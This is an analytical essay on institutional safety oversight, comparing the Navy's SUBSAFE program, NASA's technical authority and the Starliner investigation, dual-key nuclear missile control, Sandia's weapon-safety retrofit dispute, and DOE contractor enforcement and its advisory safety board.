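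### Counting lost submarines

Sullivan told the committee that the Navy had lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about twenty more since then, but it has lost one, *Scorpion*, which sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

This comparison is too generous to SUBSAFE. Thirteen of the sixteen losses came before the end of 1945, when submarines were cruder and the Navy was running many of them in wartime. It lost three more before SUBSAFE began, and of those, only *Thresher* involved the kind of flooding SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. *Cochino* sank after a battery explosion and fire in 1949, and *Stickleback* after a collision in 1958.

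One flooding loss in 18 years is very little data to calculate from. If that had been the true rate and it had not changed, the Navy would have had about a 3 per cent chance of going the next 63 years without another such loss, so the risk of flooding probably fell. But the Navy started the program because of an accident, and a count that ends with that accident will make the earlier period look worse than it was. Better steel, welding and training would also have helped even without a separate authority.

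The Navy can say it has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine because *Scorpion*, which sank, was not certified. The Navy had put off much of the submarine's SUBSAFE work to return it to sea sooner, and it sailed under a depth limit instead. Sullivan told the committee that the evidence pointed to a cause the program would not have prevented. He may be right, though experts still disagree about why *Scorpion* sank.

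The loss of *Scorpion* complicates the argument, whatever its cause. Five years after *Thresher* was lost, a Navy short of submarines could still postpone the safety work on one of them. A count of certified submarines leaves out those whose safety work was postponed to meet the schedule.

Near-disasters may be more informative than losses. In 2005 the SUBSAFE-certified submarine *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain near Guam at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and reached port, which is the kind of recovery SUBSAFE is meant to make possible.

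Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who spoke at the Columbia board's forum on safety programs, gives the separation of powers much of the credit. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she explains that program managers can choose only among options that the technical authority has found acceptable. But she also credits the narrow scope, the strict rules of evidence, the audits and the yearly training, where staff are reminded how *Thresher*'s crew died. An agency that copied only the separation of powers might benefit much less.

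### What NASA did with the recommendation

NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. In its 2004 plan for applying the board's report across the agency, NASA described the center as a source of independent testing and analysis. The center has expert engineers but does not grant waivers. NASA gave that job to its chief engineer, whom it made the independent technical authority in early 2005. He issued "warrants" to individual engineers, each of whom took charge of the requirements for a particular system or discipline.

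Leveson and her colleagues built a computer model of this arrangement the same year. In about three-quarters of their runs, the authority stayed effective. In the rest, it gained influence quickly and then lost it, and the risk of an accident rose. After a series of safe flights, managers began to see the authority as less necessary, its best people left, and it lost the standing to say no. The number of outstanding waivers gave poor early warning because it increased only after the risk had risen.

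The proportions depend on the modellers' assumptions about how people at NASA behave, so they are not a forecast. But the collapse is plausible, and it resembles what happened to NASA's safety offices after *Challenger*.

NASA dropped the warrants within about two years. It divided the authority among three groups, for engineering, safety and health, and ran much of it through the directors of its field centers. Its rules require people in these posts to have funding independent of the program they check, which meets one of the board's main demands. The authority is still closer to the programs than the board wanted, because a center director also needs programs to keep the center's staff employed.

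The rules also give dissenters a formal route. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and present them together to the next level of management. The disagreement can go up to the NASA administrator. This is much better than an email that never leaves the engineering department, as happened with several warnings about *Columbia*. However, a program manager who thinks that waiting would harm the program may proceed "at risk" during the dispute, as long as he informs the next level up.

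### Starliner

NASA's new system faced a hard test in 2024, involving a spacecraft the agency had not designed. Ten years earlier, NASA had awarded fixed-price contracts to Boeing ($4.2 billion) and SpaceX ($2.6 billion) to fly astronauts to the space station. The companies own their spacecraft, and NASA buys the flights and certifies that each vehicle is safe enough to carry people.

Boeing's Starliner first flew with a crew in June 2024, carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Five thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and it could not move forward to dock until controllers got four of them working again. NASA sent the capsule home empty in September. Wilmore and Williams, who had expected to be away for about a week, came back on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

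NASA released its investigators' report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* gives a full account of it, apart from the technical passages that NASA blacked out, some at Boeing's direction. The investigators named three root causes, all organisational. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and its thrusters ran outside their qualified range. NASA had taken a "hands-off approach" in the program's early years and never learned enough about the spacecraft. The program also wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted more risk.

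Tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might overheat. Thrusters failed on that flight and again on the second uncrewed flight in 2022, but NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. After a software fault spoiled the 2019 mission, NASA had responded mostly by overseeing Boeing's software more closely. It promised to put its own staff alongside Boeing's programmers and to audit more of the code. These steps made sense given the software fault, but they did not address the thruster problem.

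NASA knew too little about the spacecraft for two reasons. The first was that it had bought a service, which gave it fewer rights to inspect the product. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Jared Isaacman, who became NASA administrator in December 2025, said this "limited-touch" approach had left the agency without the knowledge to certify a spacecraft confidently. The second was that NASA neglected the rights it had. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (June 2026) found that the contract gave NASA limited access to data from Boeing's flight simulator. NASA did not use that access and so never fully analysed the failures in the simulations.

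A better contract would fix the first problem but not the second. The shuttle program had made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when it handed most operations to one contractor. The board found that NASA had moved from "oversight", in which its own people inspected the work, to "insight", in which they mostly reviewed the contractor's data. NASA had cut mandatory inspections by more than half and lost many of the engineers who understood the shuttle.

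For 41 months of the five years before its crewed flight, the Starliner program was within six months of a planned launch date. Some staff felt that they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes one who told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." A formal route for dissent is of little use when staff have stopped raising concerns.

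It was unclear which of the two organisations was responsible, much as Rickover would have predicted. Another employee complained that people blamed Boeing while nobody admitted that NASA was responsible for its own program. Isaacman publicly admitted this in NASA's announcement, saying that Boeing built Starliner but NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts on it.

Wattles (2026) reported in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* that NASA at first let the program office investigate itself. NASA took 21 months to place the Starliner flight in its most serious class of mishap. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, thought a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who had authority to decide how the crew came home.

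It is less clear how much of this counts against a separate technical authority. NASA had one throughout. Its rules require the technical authorities to agree before a program accepts a remaining safety risk, so they presumably agreed to the risk from the thrusters. If so, they may have relied on the same thin information as everyone else, and they may also have wanted what the program wanted. Isaacman said the goal of having two providers had influenced engineering decisions, and NASA's leaders held that goal as much as the program office did. An independent engineer can resist a program manager's deadline more easily than a goal the whole agency shares.

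The decision to send Starliner home empty counts in favour of the system. The people who doubted the capsule won after an exhausting summer of meetings, some with shouting, whereas the engineers who worried about *Columbia* never persuaded their managers. Another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one to control the capsule in one direction. Starliner landed safely, so a crew would have survived, but one more failure would have killed them.

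Isaacman wants to rebuild NASA's own engineering staff, though the agency's Office of Inspector General warned that staff shortages might hamper NASA's oversight of Boeing. In late September 2026, NASA decided to fly Starliner again, but without astronauts until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026). Further safety redesigns have to come first.

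### The signature a program manager needs

Sceptics' objection that a program manager can ignore a safety adviser has less force when the safety office can withhold something the manager needs. The objection does apply to the shuttle program, where managers could ignore the safety staff's advice.

Under SUBSAFE, a program manager needs two signatures on every exception, one from the technical authority and one from the office that verifies compliance. At NASA, the program manager can sign to accept a remaining safety risk only if the technical authority formally agrees that it is acceptable. If the risk is to human life, the people who will bear it, or their representatives, must also consent.

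The contract already contains the requirement, so these signatures work without appearing on it, and the safety office doesn't have to give anyone orders. If the technical authority refuses an exception, the requirement still applies, and a contractor that has not met it has not delivered what the government bought.

In the example of the bypassed interlock, the engineer's signature gives her much more control over what the government accepts than over what happens in the plant. If the specification calls for an interlock and only her office can grant exceptions, the program manager cannot excuse the contractor from fitting one. The engineer can also refuse to certify anything the contractor made while the interlock was bypassed. But she still needs the contracting officer to stop the running machine.

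The power to rule on waivers gives an engineer no control over a hazard that no requirement covers. The board also wanted the technical authority to write the standards and define anomalies. Starliner shows that the authority needs access to the contractor's data too, because an engineer can't write a requirement for a weakness she has never seen.

An office that bears none of the consequences of delay may also withhold approval too often. The board itself warned that extra layers of protection complicate an organisation and can themselves cause failures. The usual remedy is to let the program manager appeal to an official responsible for both safety and the schedule. That official may want the launch as badly as the program manager does, but he can overrule the engineers only on the record and with their reasons in front of him.

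## The case for requiring two agencies to consent

Advocates of dual control want the second signature to come from another agency, because everyone in the first may want the launch to go ahead. The outside signer has a different boss and budget, and gets no credit when the program finishes on time.

Requiring two agencies to consent matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as launching a missile. A crew that holds a missile back by mistake can still launch it the next day. If both agencies must agree, an impatient general or a garbled order in one of them cannot cause a catastrophe alone. The requirement causes delay, which seems minor compared with an accidental nuclear explosion.

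Two agencies can share control over using a weapon or over building it safely. The rule works much better for use.

### Two keys for Thor

In February 1958 Britain agreed to take sixty American Thor missiles, each with a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead of 1.44 megatons. The Royal Air Force (RAF) would operate the missiles, but the Americans would keep custody of the warheads. Launching the missiles was to be "a matter for joint decision by the two governments".

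According to Twigge and Scott's *The Other Other Missiles of October* (2000), an RAF officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The RAF officer took orders through Bomber Command, and the American through Strategic Air Command. The missile stayed on the ground without the British key, and if a British crew acted alone, the warhead should not have produced a nuclear explosion. The American detachment also maintained the warheads and trained the RAF crews, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

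The original plan added distance as a stronger barrier. The Americans would have stored the warheads away from the missiles, so that nobody could fire one in a hurry. But getting the missiles ready would have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at the Lakenheath air base, or 24 hours if they were at the main missile bases. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the two sides decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, which cut the time to 15 minutes.

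This left the American veto weak. A memorandum to the US Secretary of State objected that America could hardly claim custody of a warhead on another country's missile when "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". The same year, an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. Technicians corrected the fault on all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system.

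Twigge and Scott conclude that the American veto was the weaker one. They think a British crew might have been able to arm a missile without American permission, since the Thors never had the coded locks that the United States later put on many of its weapons. It is nearly inconceivable that the Americans could have done the same without British consent, because only one American took part in each launch and he could not have run the missile by himself.

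The keys also gave no protection against accidents. British officials saw a remote chance that lightning could set off a warhead, and this worry delayed the decision to fit the warheads. The keys did not control how ready the missiles were to launch, either. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Bomber Command raised the alert level of its missiles and bombers. Its commander, Sir Kenneth Cross, later said he had acted on his own initiative because he could not reach the Air Ministry or the Americans by telephone, but one of his senior officers remembered constant contact with both. If Cross was right, one man could raise the alert level without a second key, even though the Soviet Union could have read that step as preparation for an attack.

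All the Thor units had closed by September 1963, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*. No crew had fired a Thor without authority, but a few years with sixty missiles is too short a record to prove much.

### An agreement that did not mention safety

The law gave the AEC a near-monopoly on making nuclear weapons, so the American armed services depended on it for theirs. The two sides divided the work in a 1953 agreement, which their successors have kept largely unchanged. The services write the military requirements for each weapon, and in the years after the agreement they also took custody of the finished weapons. The civilian agency designs and produces the warheads through contractor-run laboratories. One of these, Sandia in Albuquerque, New Mexico, designs most of the parts other than the nuclear explosive, including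 the electrical system.

The 1953 agreement did not address safety, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). Stevens spent three decades at Sandia, much of it on weapon safety. The omission made sense at the time because crews kept the nuclear core out of the bomb until shortly before use. A fire on the ground could set off the conventional explosive, but without the core it could not cause a nuclear blast.

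In the mid-1950s designers began sealing the core inside the explosive. Every weapon on a base was now complete, and an accidental nuclear explosion depended on whether electric current could reach the detonators. The civilian agency became responsible for preventing such an explosion mainly because it designed the circuits. The two departments did not put the arrangement into a memorandum until 1983. The memorandum gave them "dual-agency judgment and responsibility" for safety, security and control.

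This joint judgement took place mainly in safety committees, which the Department of Defense established by directive in 1960. Each committee studied a complete weapon system, including the aircraft or missile that carried the weapon. Most of the voting members were military officers, and one came from the AEC. Dissenting members could put their objections in the committee's report. Stevens counts about fifty such minority opinions in the first fifteen years, and the AEC member, the only civilian, wrote or joined more than 90 per cent of them.

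One of these opinions concerned the Navy's Polaris missile. In 1970 committee members worried that a knowledgeable sailor could tamper with the metal shields around the launch circuits and launch a missile. After the Navy proposed immediate measures, the military members who had shared the worry stopped supporting the opinion. The AEC's member, Richard Shay, kept objecting. He arranged a demonstration of how easily someone could get through the shields, and AEC headquarters took his side. The Navy eventually had to make changes across the fleet that cost millions of dollars. This is one of the best examples in favor of dual control, because the Navy's own reviewers had been ready to accept the risk.

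### One in a million

The two agencies also needed to agree on how safe a weapon had to be. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set two limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation. It could be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation, and no more than one in a million if the weapon was in an accident, such as an aircraft fire.

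Earlier requirements had ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000, and officials did not always say whether they meant per year or per lifetime. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons. If each had a one in 20,000 chance of going off by accident during its life, one or two of them probably would. If each had a one in a billion chance, the chance that any of the 30,000 would go off is about one in 33,000.

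The civilian agency designs the safety features, but the military sets the numerical safety limits. According to a Department of Defense manual, the Defense Department writes the limits into each weapon's requirements, and the Department of Energy, the AEC's successor, then has to meet them. A weapon designed before 1968 was built to an older document.

Walske had to defend his limits in 1972, when the Army was preparing to deploy Safeguard, a missile system meant to shoot down incoming warheads. The Army's safety committee had concluded unanimously that the design did not meet the standards, after a Sandia adviser persuaded it that the circuits might behave unpredictably in an accident. The Army's project office appealed to Walske and proposed a looser limit. It argued that his limit of one in a million applied only to the warhead, and that the Army's own equipment could add to the risk.

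Walske rejected this and ordered a joint technical review. A Sandia analyst found that a single electrical fault could fire the launch circuits of Sprint, one of the system's two missiles. The engineers corrected that fault but could not correct some others in time, so a new rule kept the warhead disconnected until crews were about to lower the missile into its silo. The two agencies found the hazard together, but the project office acted only because an official with authority over the Army made it do so.

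The civilian agency never had a clear veto. It claimed the military could not give final approval to a weapon's safety rules without its concurrence. The Department of Defense thought it only had to coordinate with the agency, which is closer to asking for comments. The Secretary of Defense could also grant interim approval alone if he judged a deployment urgent.

The committees could also outvote the civilian. In 1983 the Army wanted crews of its Pershing II missile to practise the countdown up to one second before launch, using a missile with live igniters and a real warhead. The crew would enter simulated codes but actually turn the launch key. Stevens, who was advising the committee, drafted a statement that the exercise lacked adequate safeguards. The committee voted it down five to two, so it became another minority opinion.

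### Two reviewers and a calculation

How much a second agency helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each agency independently catches 90 per cent of hazards. If either can stop the work, a hazard gets through only when both miss it, which happens 1 per cent of the time (10 per cent of 10 per cent). If both have to agree to stop the work, a hazard gets through whenever at least one of them misses it. Both catch it 81 per cent of the time, so 19 per cent of hazards get through, compared with 10 per cent for a single agency.

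Now suppose that each agency also raises a false alarm over 5 per cent of harmless steps.

| Rule | Hazards missed | Harmless steps stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, either can stop work | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to stop | 19% | 0.25% |
| Either can stop work, but the second copies the first half the time | 5.5% | about 7.4% |

Letting either agency stop the work nearly doubles the number of needless stops. Almost anyone would accept that for a missile launch. But during routine maintenance, where most steps are harmless, the agencies would stop nearly one harmless step in ten, and people would soon look for ways around the reviewers.

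The political scientist Martin Landau made the general case for this kind of duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), at a time when reformers regarded overlapping agencies as waste. He pointed out that engineers add spare parts on purpose, so that a machine can be more reliable than any of its components. A car with two separate braking systems, for example, can still stop if one fails. He thought governments could gain in the same way, because a single failure can bring down an administration with no overlap, even one that looks efficient. In his view, the American constitution already provided this protection through its overlapping branches.

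Landau's argument requires the parts to fail independently. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, doubts that people in organisations fail that way. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he considers proposals to put more guards on nuclear sites. A cause that defeats one guard may also defeat the next. Guards may shirk because they assume a colleague is watching. Even if the extra protection works, managers may feel safe enough to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Each new guard is also one more person who might help a thief.

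The last row of the table shows what happens if the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's judgement half the time. In those cases there is effectively one reviewer, who misses 10 per cent of hazards. In the other cases, the two together miss 1 per cent. The average is 5.5 per cent, so the copying removes half the benefit of adding the second reviewer.

American weapons work had some of the weaknesses Sagan describes. Both agencies worked to delivery dates based on a stockpile plan that the President approved each year. In the mid-1950s, a Sandia engineer found a defect in a safety switch, and a vice president told him that he could not delay the schedule to fix it. The engineers fixed it in time anyway. A general ran the AEC office that supervised Sandia, and its staff included military officers, so the civilian reviewer was less separate from the military than it appeared on the organisation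 chart.

The minority opinions are evidence for Landau's argument, because a civilian who disagreed with the officers that often was not copying them. But the calculation depends on how many hazards both agencies missed, which nobody can count.

### The bombs that waited for a repair

The harder test of dual control began in late 1973, when Robert Peurifoy, the new director of weapon development at Sandia, reviewed the weapons in service and decided that many of the older bombs were unsafe. Aircraft carrying these bombs were kept ready to take off at short notice. Sandia's engineers had burned and crushed weapon parts and found that they could no longer predict where current would flow through them. A charred circuit board, for example, can conduct electricity where it was designed to insulate.

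Sandia was already building a remedy into new designs. It put the critical parts behind switches called strong links, which operate only on a distinctive signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Other parts, called weak links, fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate. Peurifoy wanted to install this system in the old bombs.

He had to persuade his own laboratory first. When Sandia's senior managers heard the proposal in February 1974, their reactions ranged from indifference to opposition. Two vice presidents argued that a retrofit would suggest that Sandia had made mistakes and would take resources from new research. They also said that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones.

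Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, then briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the AEC's weapons office. The briefing produced nothing, so Fowler put the warning in a letter on November 15, 1974. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reprints the letter, under the subject "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile". Fowler proposed that the two agencies retire or retrofit seven weapon types and replace four more over ten years. Until then, aircraft should carry the old bombs on alert only for missions that national security absolutely required.

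The right people knew about the problem. Graves and Donald Cotter, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, visited Sandia to see a display of burned weapon parts and, by Stevens's account, became angry. Cotter had worked at Sandia and helped design its early safety switches. Peurifoy's colleagues kept giving the briefing for fifteen years, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had heard it.

Knowing about the safety problems was not enough to fix them, because so many people had to agree. In May 1975 the Military Liaison Committee approved a joint safety study of the entire stockpile, with technical groups from each service and from the civilian agency. Stevens admired the study but saw the demand for it largely as a way to put off a decision. Sandia turned the results into a schedule of repairs and retirements, which the Department of Energy sent to the Pentagon in September 1978.

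The Pentagon replied the following March. It endorsed the goal of a safer stockpile but preferred replacing old weapons to retrofitting them, and would consider a retrofit only if it did not interfere with making new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed retrofit programs, asked for more studies of ten weapon systems and wanted to leave out seventeen others.

The Department of Energy also had to pay for the repairs out of its weapons budget and carry them out in the same factories that were building the new weapons the services had ordered. In April 1980 Sandia's president told a House committee that the budget left out the money for the program. The department had to deliver new weapons by fixed dates but had no comparable deadline for making the old ones safer.

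The sceptics pointed out that no American nuclear weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and that money spent on a bomb near retirement would buy only a few years of extra safety. A consultant to the Air Force also disputed Sandia's engineering. He thought that a severe accident would short out the circuits and disable the bomb, making it unreliable but not dangerous. He might have been right about most accidents, but Walske's limit allowed no more than one exception in a million, and no one could show that burned circuits would behave that predictably.

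The Air Force did make some changes by itself. After Peurifoy briefed its inspector general in 1980 and January 1981, the Air Force improved firefighting at its bomber bases and changed how crews started the engines of B-52s on alert. These measures did not alter the bombs, so it could adopt them without asking the Department of Energy to redesign or build anything.

Stevens took part in the dispute on Sandia's side, so his account of other people's motives calls for some caution. But outsiders shared his frustration with the delay. A presidential task group that studied the program in 1985 was distressed that the repairs had taken more than five years. A second group, which reported to the Department of Energy in 1988, urged it to take the lead on safety.

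The House Armed Services Committee then asked a panel of scientists led by the physicist Sidney Drell to look at the problem again. In its 1990 report to Congress, the panel started from those two reviews, which it said had dealt with "long-standing concerns with stockpile safety". In June 1990, six months before the report came out, the Secretary of Defense had taken a short-range missile off the bombers on alert. The missile was one of the weapons that worried Peurifoy most.

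In a tribute to Peurifoy, Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) says it took twelve years for the last weapons he thought unsafe to leave alert and the stockpile. That count must start after Fowler's letter, because the letter was nearly sixteen years old when those missiles came off alert.

### The Nuclear Weapons Council

Congress had by then created the Nuclear Weapons Council to settle such disputes. The council, which began work in 1987, replaced the Military Liaison Committee and had the job of considering safety problems in existing and proposed weapons. The Pentagon's head of research and engineering chaired it, and the other two members were the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior official from the Department of Energy. For most of the council's first three and a half years, the Department of Energy sent only acting officials because the post that should have supplied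 its member was vacant.

By 2024, the council had grown to five members under section 179 of title 10 of the US Code, and only the head of the NNSA came from the Department of Energy. The NNSA head was to chair meetings on subjects that mainly concerned that department, but the council decided by majority vote which meetings these were, so the four defence members could keep the chair if they wanted it.

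The basic division of labour has not changed since 1953. The NNSA designs, builds and repairs the warheads, and the military states what it needs and holds the finished weapons. The council coordinates the two and reviews the NNSA's budget. It also brings together the people who must agree to a retrofit, which would have reduced Fowler's need to seek agreement by letter. But the military still does not have to act on the NNSA's warnings.

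### Consent to proceed and consent to change

Either government could keep a Thor missile on the ground by refusing consent to launch it. Repairs to the old bombs also needed the agreement of two agencies, but a refusal there left a doubtful bomb under an aircraft's wing.

If two agencies each independently recognise 90 per cent of hazards, requiring both to consent before a dangerous step lets only 1 per cent of hazards through, because either agency can stop the step. The same requirement applied to repairs leaves 19 per cent of hazards in place, because both agencies must recognise a hazard before it is fixed. A retrofit needed consent from more than two parties. If Sandia's managers, the Department of Energy, the Pentagon and the people who wrote the budget each independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a worthwhile repair, all four would agree only about 66 per cent of the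 time.

Of the five powers, both agencies had the power to inspect the bombs. The military set the requirements and could stop the danger by taking the bombs off alert. The civilian agency could order Sandia to design a repair, but needed the military's cooperation to install it in weapons the military held. Neither agency could penalise the other for doing nothing. Sandia, the contractor, saw the hazard first but had none of these powers over its customers.

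Letting approvals expire could improve the arrangement. Both agencies would have to renew their consent every year before aircraft could carry a type of bomb on alert. If either agency had serious doubts about the bomb, aircraft would stop carrying it until it was repaired. Fowler's letter similarly proposed limiting alert flights in the meantime.

The military could reasonably object that requiring two agencies to consent would allow civilian engineers to weaken the country's defences during a crisis. The President could have the power to overrule the engineers in writing and for a limited time. The Navy's depth limits after the loss of *Thresher* worked in a similar way, but the Navy owned the submarines and did not have to ask another agency first.

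## The case for a regulator outside the contract

The Navy and NASA were both customers overseeing the safety of their own purchases when the Navy limited its submarines' depth and NASA sent Starliner home without a crew. Advocates of an outside regulator expect any customer to fail at such oversight eventually, however it organizes itself internally, because it wants what the contractor is making.

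A customer that stops its contractor's work delays its own program, and on a cost-reimbursement contract it usually pays for the delay. The customer may also share the blame for the hazard. If a contractor skipped an inspection to meet the customer's deadline, an honest report on the contractor will embarrass the customer. A second customer adds little protection if both want new deliveries more than repairs.

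Suppose the plant with the bypassed interlock needed a licence to run its test machine, and the licence required a working interlock. An inspector from the licensing body could order the manager to switch the machine off without going through the contracting officer, because running it in breach of the licence would be illegal whatever the contract said.

In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed shut for about two years. This was expensive for the owners, but the NRC did not depend on the plant's electricity.

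The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) exists because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which wanted reactors built, had also been judging their safety. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) describes how the AEC handled a 1956 application from a group of utilities to build the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. The AEC's expert safety committee warned that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC withheld this report from the state's governor and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. The AEC's chairman attended the groundbreaking, and the agency gave the utilities a conditional construction permit.

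Congress responded in 1957 by requiring public hearings and the publication of safety reports. It did not separate the AEC's regulators from its promoters until 1974, when it abolished the AEC and created the NRC. By law, no other officer or agency can direct the NRC's work.

The reform covered commercial reactors but left out most of the government's own. DOE's contractors generally need no NRC licence for the department's reactors, and neither does the military for reactors the President authorises it to acquire. The Atomic Energy Act still describes the Secretary of Energy as both "operator and regulator" of the department's defence nuclear facilities, as quoted in Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026).

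### Two ways to make a contractor pay

DOE owns these sites and pays companies to run them. If a company works unsafely, the office that supervises the contract can reduce its fee. DOE's enforcement office can also impose civil penalties, under Part 820 of the department's regulations for nuclear safety violations and under Part 851 for ordinary workplace safety violations.

Chan Robles' online law library reproduces the enforcement policy for Part 820 in *10 C.F.R. Subpart G*. DOE's director of enforcement investigates and issues a preliminary notice of violation, which can propose a penalty. A contractor that disagrees can take the case to an administrative law judge. DOE can also issue compliance orders. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists these orders among the nuclear safety requirements that contractors must obey.

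In practice, the Department of Energy (DOE) often withholds part of a contractor's fee instead of fining it. Mid-America Conversion Services ran a plant near Paducah, Kentucky, that converts waste from uranium enrichment into a more stable form. After an event there in March 2023, DOE cited the company for two violations of Part 851, both in the most serious class, partly over confined-space hazards. DOE had already withheld $402,570 of the company's fee for that year's safety failings, including these, according to its *DOE Cites Mid America Conversion Services LLC and Omni Services* (2025). It therefore proposed no civil penalty, since Part 851 forbids both reducing a contractor's fee and fining it for the same violation.

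Losing the fee was not clearly a lighter penalty than a fine would have been. The maximum penalty under Part 851 in 2025 was $121,876 per violation, according to CustomsMobile, so two violations lasting a day each would have cost the company at most $243,752. But each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation, and the lost fee also covered other failings.

The Department of Energy has made the same choice under Part 820. Fluor-BWXT Portsmouth, the contractor cleaning up a former enrichment site in Ohio, committed nuclear safety violations. The department cut the company's fee by $2.6 million, partly because of the violations, and then used its discretion to propose no civil penalty.

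A fee reduction is simpler than a legal case, and it can cost the contractor more. But advocates of an outside regulator object that the office deciding the reduction also needs the contractor to finish the work. A separate enforcement office could make up for that office's leniency by fining the contractor, but under Part 851 even a small fee reduction can rule out a fine.

The legal route is also slow. DOE's *Final Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2026), issued under Part 820 in January 2026, covers failures from 2019 to 2022. A worker at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina lost a thumb in August 2025, and the contractor received a preliminary notice more than a year later, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2026). Penalties like these may make the next manager more careful, but to halt a machine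 that is running now, DOE has to use its power to stop work. The contract leaves that decision to DOE, the customer.

### A watchdog that can only advise

Congress doubted this arrangement in 1988, when many people worried about how well DOE protected its workers and neighbours. It created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency with seats for five experts. The Board can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot order a repair, stop work or fine anyone. DOE can reject its recommendations if it responds publicly, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38*.

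In 2019 the Board made a recommendation about the Savannah River plants that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads, because it was worried that an earthquake could start a fire and endanger workers nearby. DOE rejected the recommendation. The Board then asked for yearly reports on the improvements DOE was making anyway, and the report due in April 2026 did not arrive.

The Board needs three members for a quorum and has been without a quorum since its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025. Thomas Summers's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* reported that Lee was still the only member in July 2026.

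The Spokesman-Review reported that the GAO had warned that after a year without a quorum, the Board could essentially offer only nonbinding advice. This matters even though DOE was always free to reject the Board's recommendations, because the Secretary must publicly accept or reject a formal recommendation but can leave informal advice unanswered.

 

While the Board lacks a quorum, its engineers can still review documents and attend meetings if DOE lets them. The law requires DOE to give "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the Board considers necessary. In an April letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reminded the Secretary that DOE may refuse access only to a person who lacks a security clearance or doesn't need the access for their duties. In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that DOE had explicitly denied eight requests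 in six months, and that the Board's difficulties with access were the worst in its history.

One dispute concerned the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. They use electrical testers that could send stray current into a nuclear explosive if something went wrong. The Board's staff began reviewing the testers and asked for 33 documents about them. The NNSA held two meetings with the staff, then paused its cooperation while it considered whether the subject was within the Board's jurisdiction, and the Board could not complete the review. The NNSA also refused to release the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex, saying those documents were for internal use.

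Some DOE officials argued that the department need not answer requests from a Board without a quorum. The NNSA also said that certain reports contained unfinished decisions or covered buildings outside the Board's remit. The concern about unfinished decisions has some merit, since officials may speak more freely about a draft plan when no outsider is listening. But the NNSA also excluded the Board from a regular safety call on the grounds that it was only for NNSA staff and their contractors, which meant the companies could hear safety discussions that were closed to their watchdog.

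The dispute was still going on in November 2026, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the Board's troubles at the Nevada nuclear site. A company that kept such records from the NRC would risk its licence, whereas the Board, when refused them, can complain to the Secretary and to Congress.

### The plan to bring in the NRC

DOE once planned to give its sites a regulator with real powers. In 1995 its own advisory committee recommended outside regulation of nearly all nuclear safety at its facilities. Secretary Hazel O'Leary agreed the following year and proposed moving the facilities to NRC regulation in stages over about a decade.

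In 1997 the two agencies signed a memorandum, quoted by Ponangi and Lutz, on the "complex legislative and regulatory issues" of the move. They then tested NRC oversight at three sites: the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and a storage pool for used reactor fuel at Savannah River.

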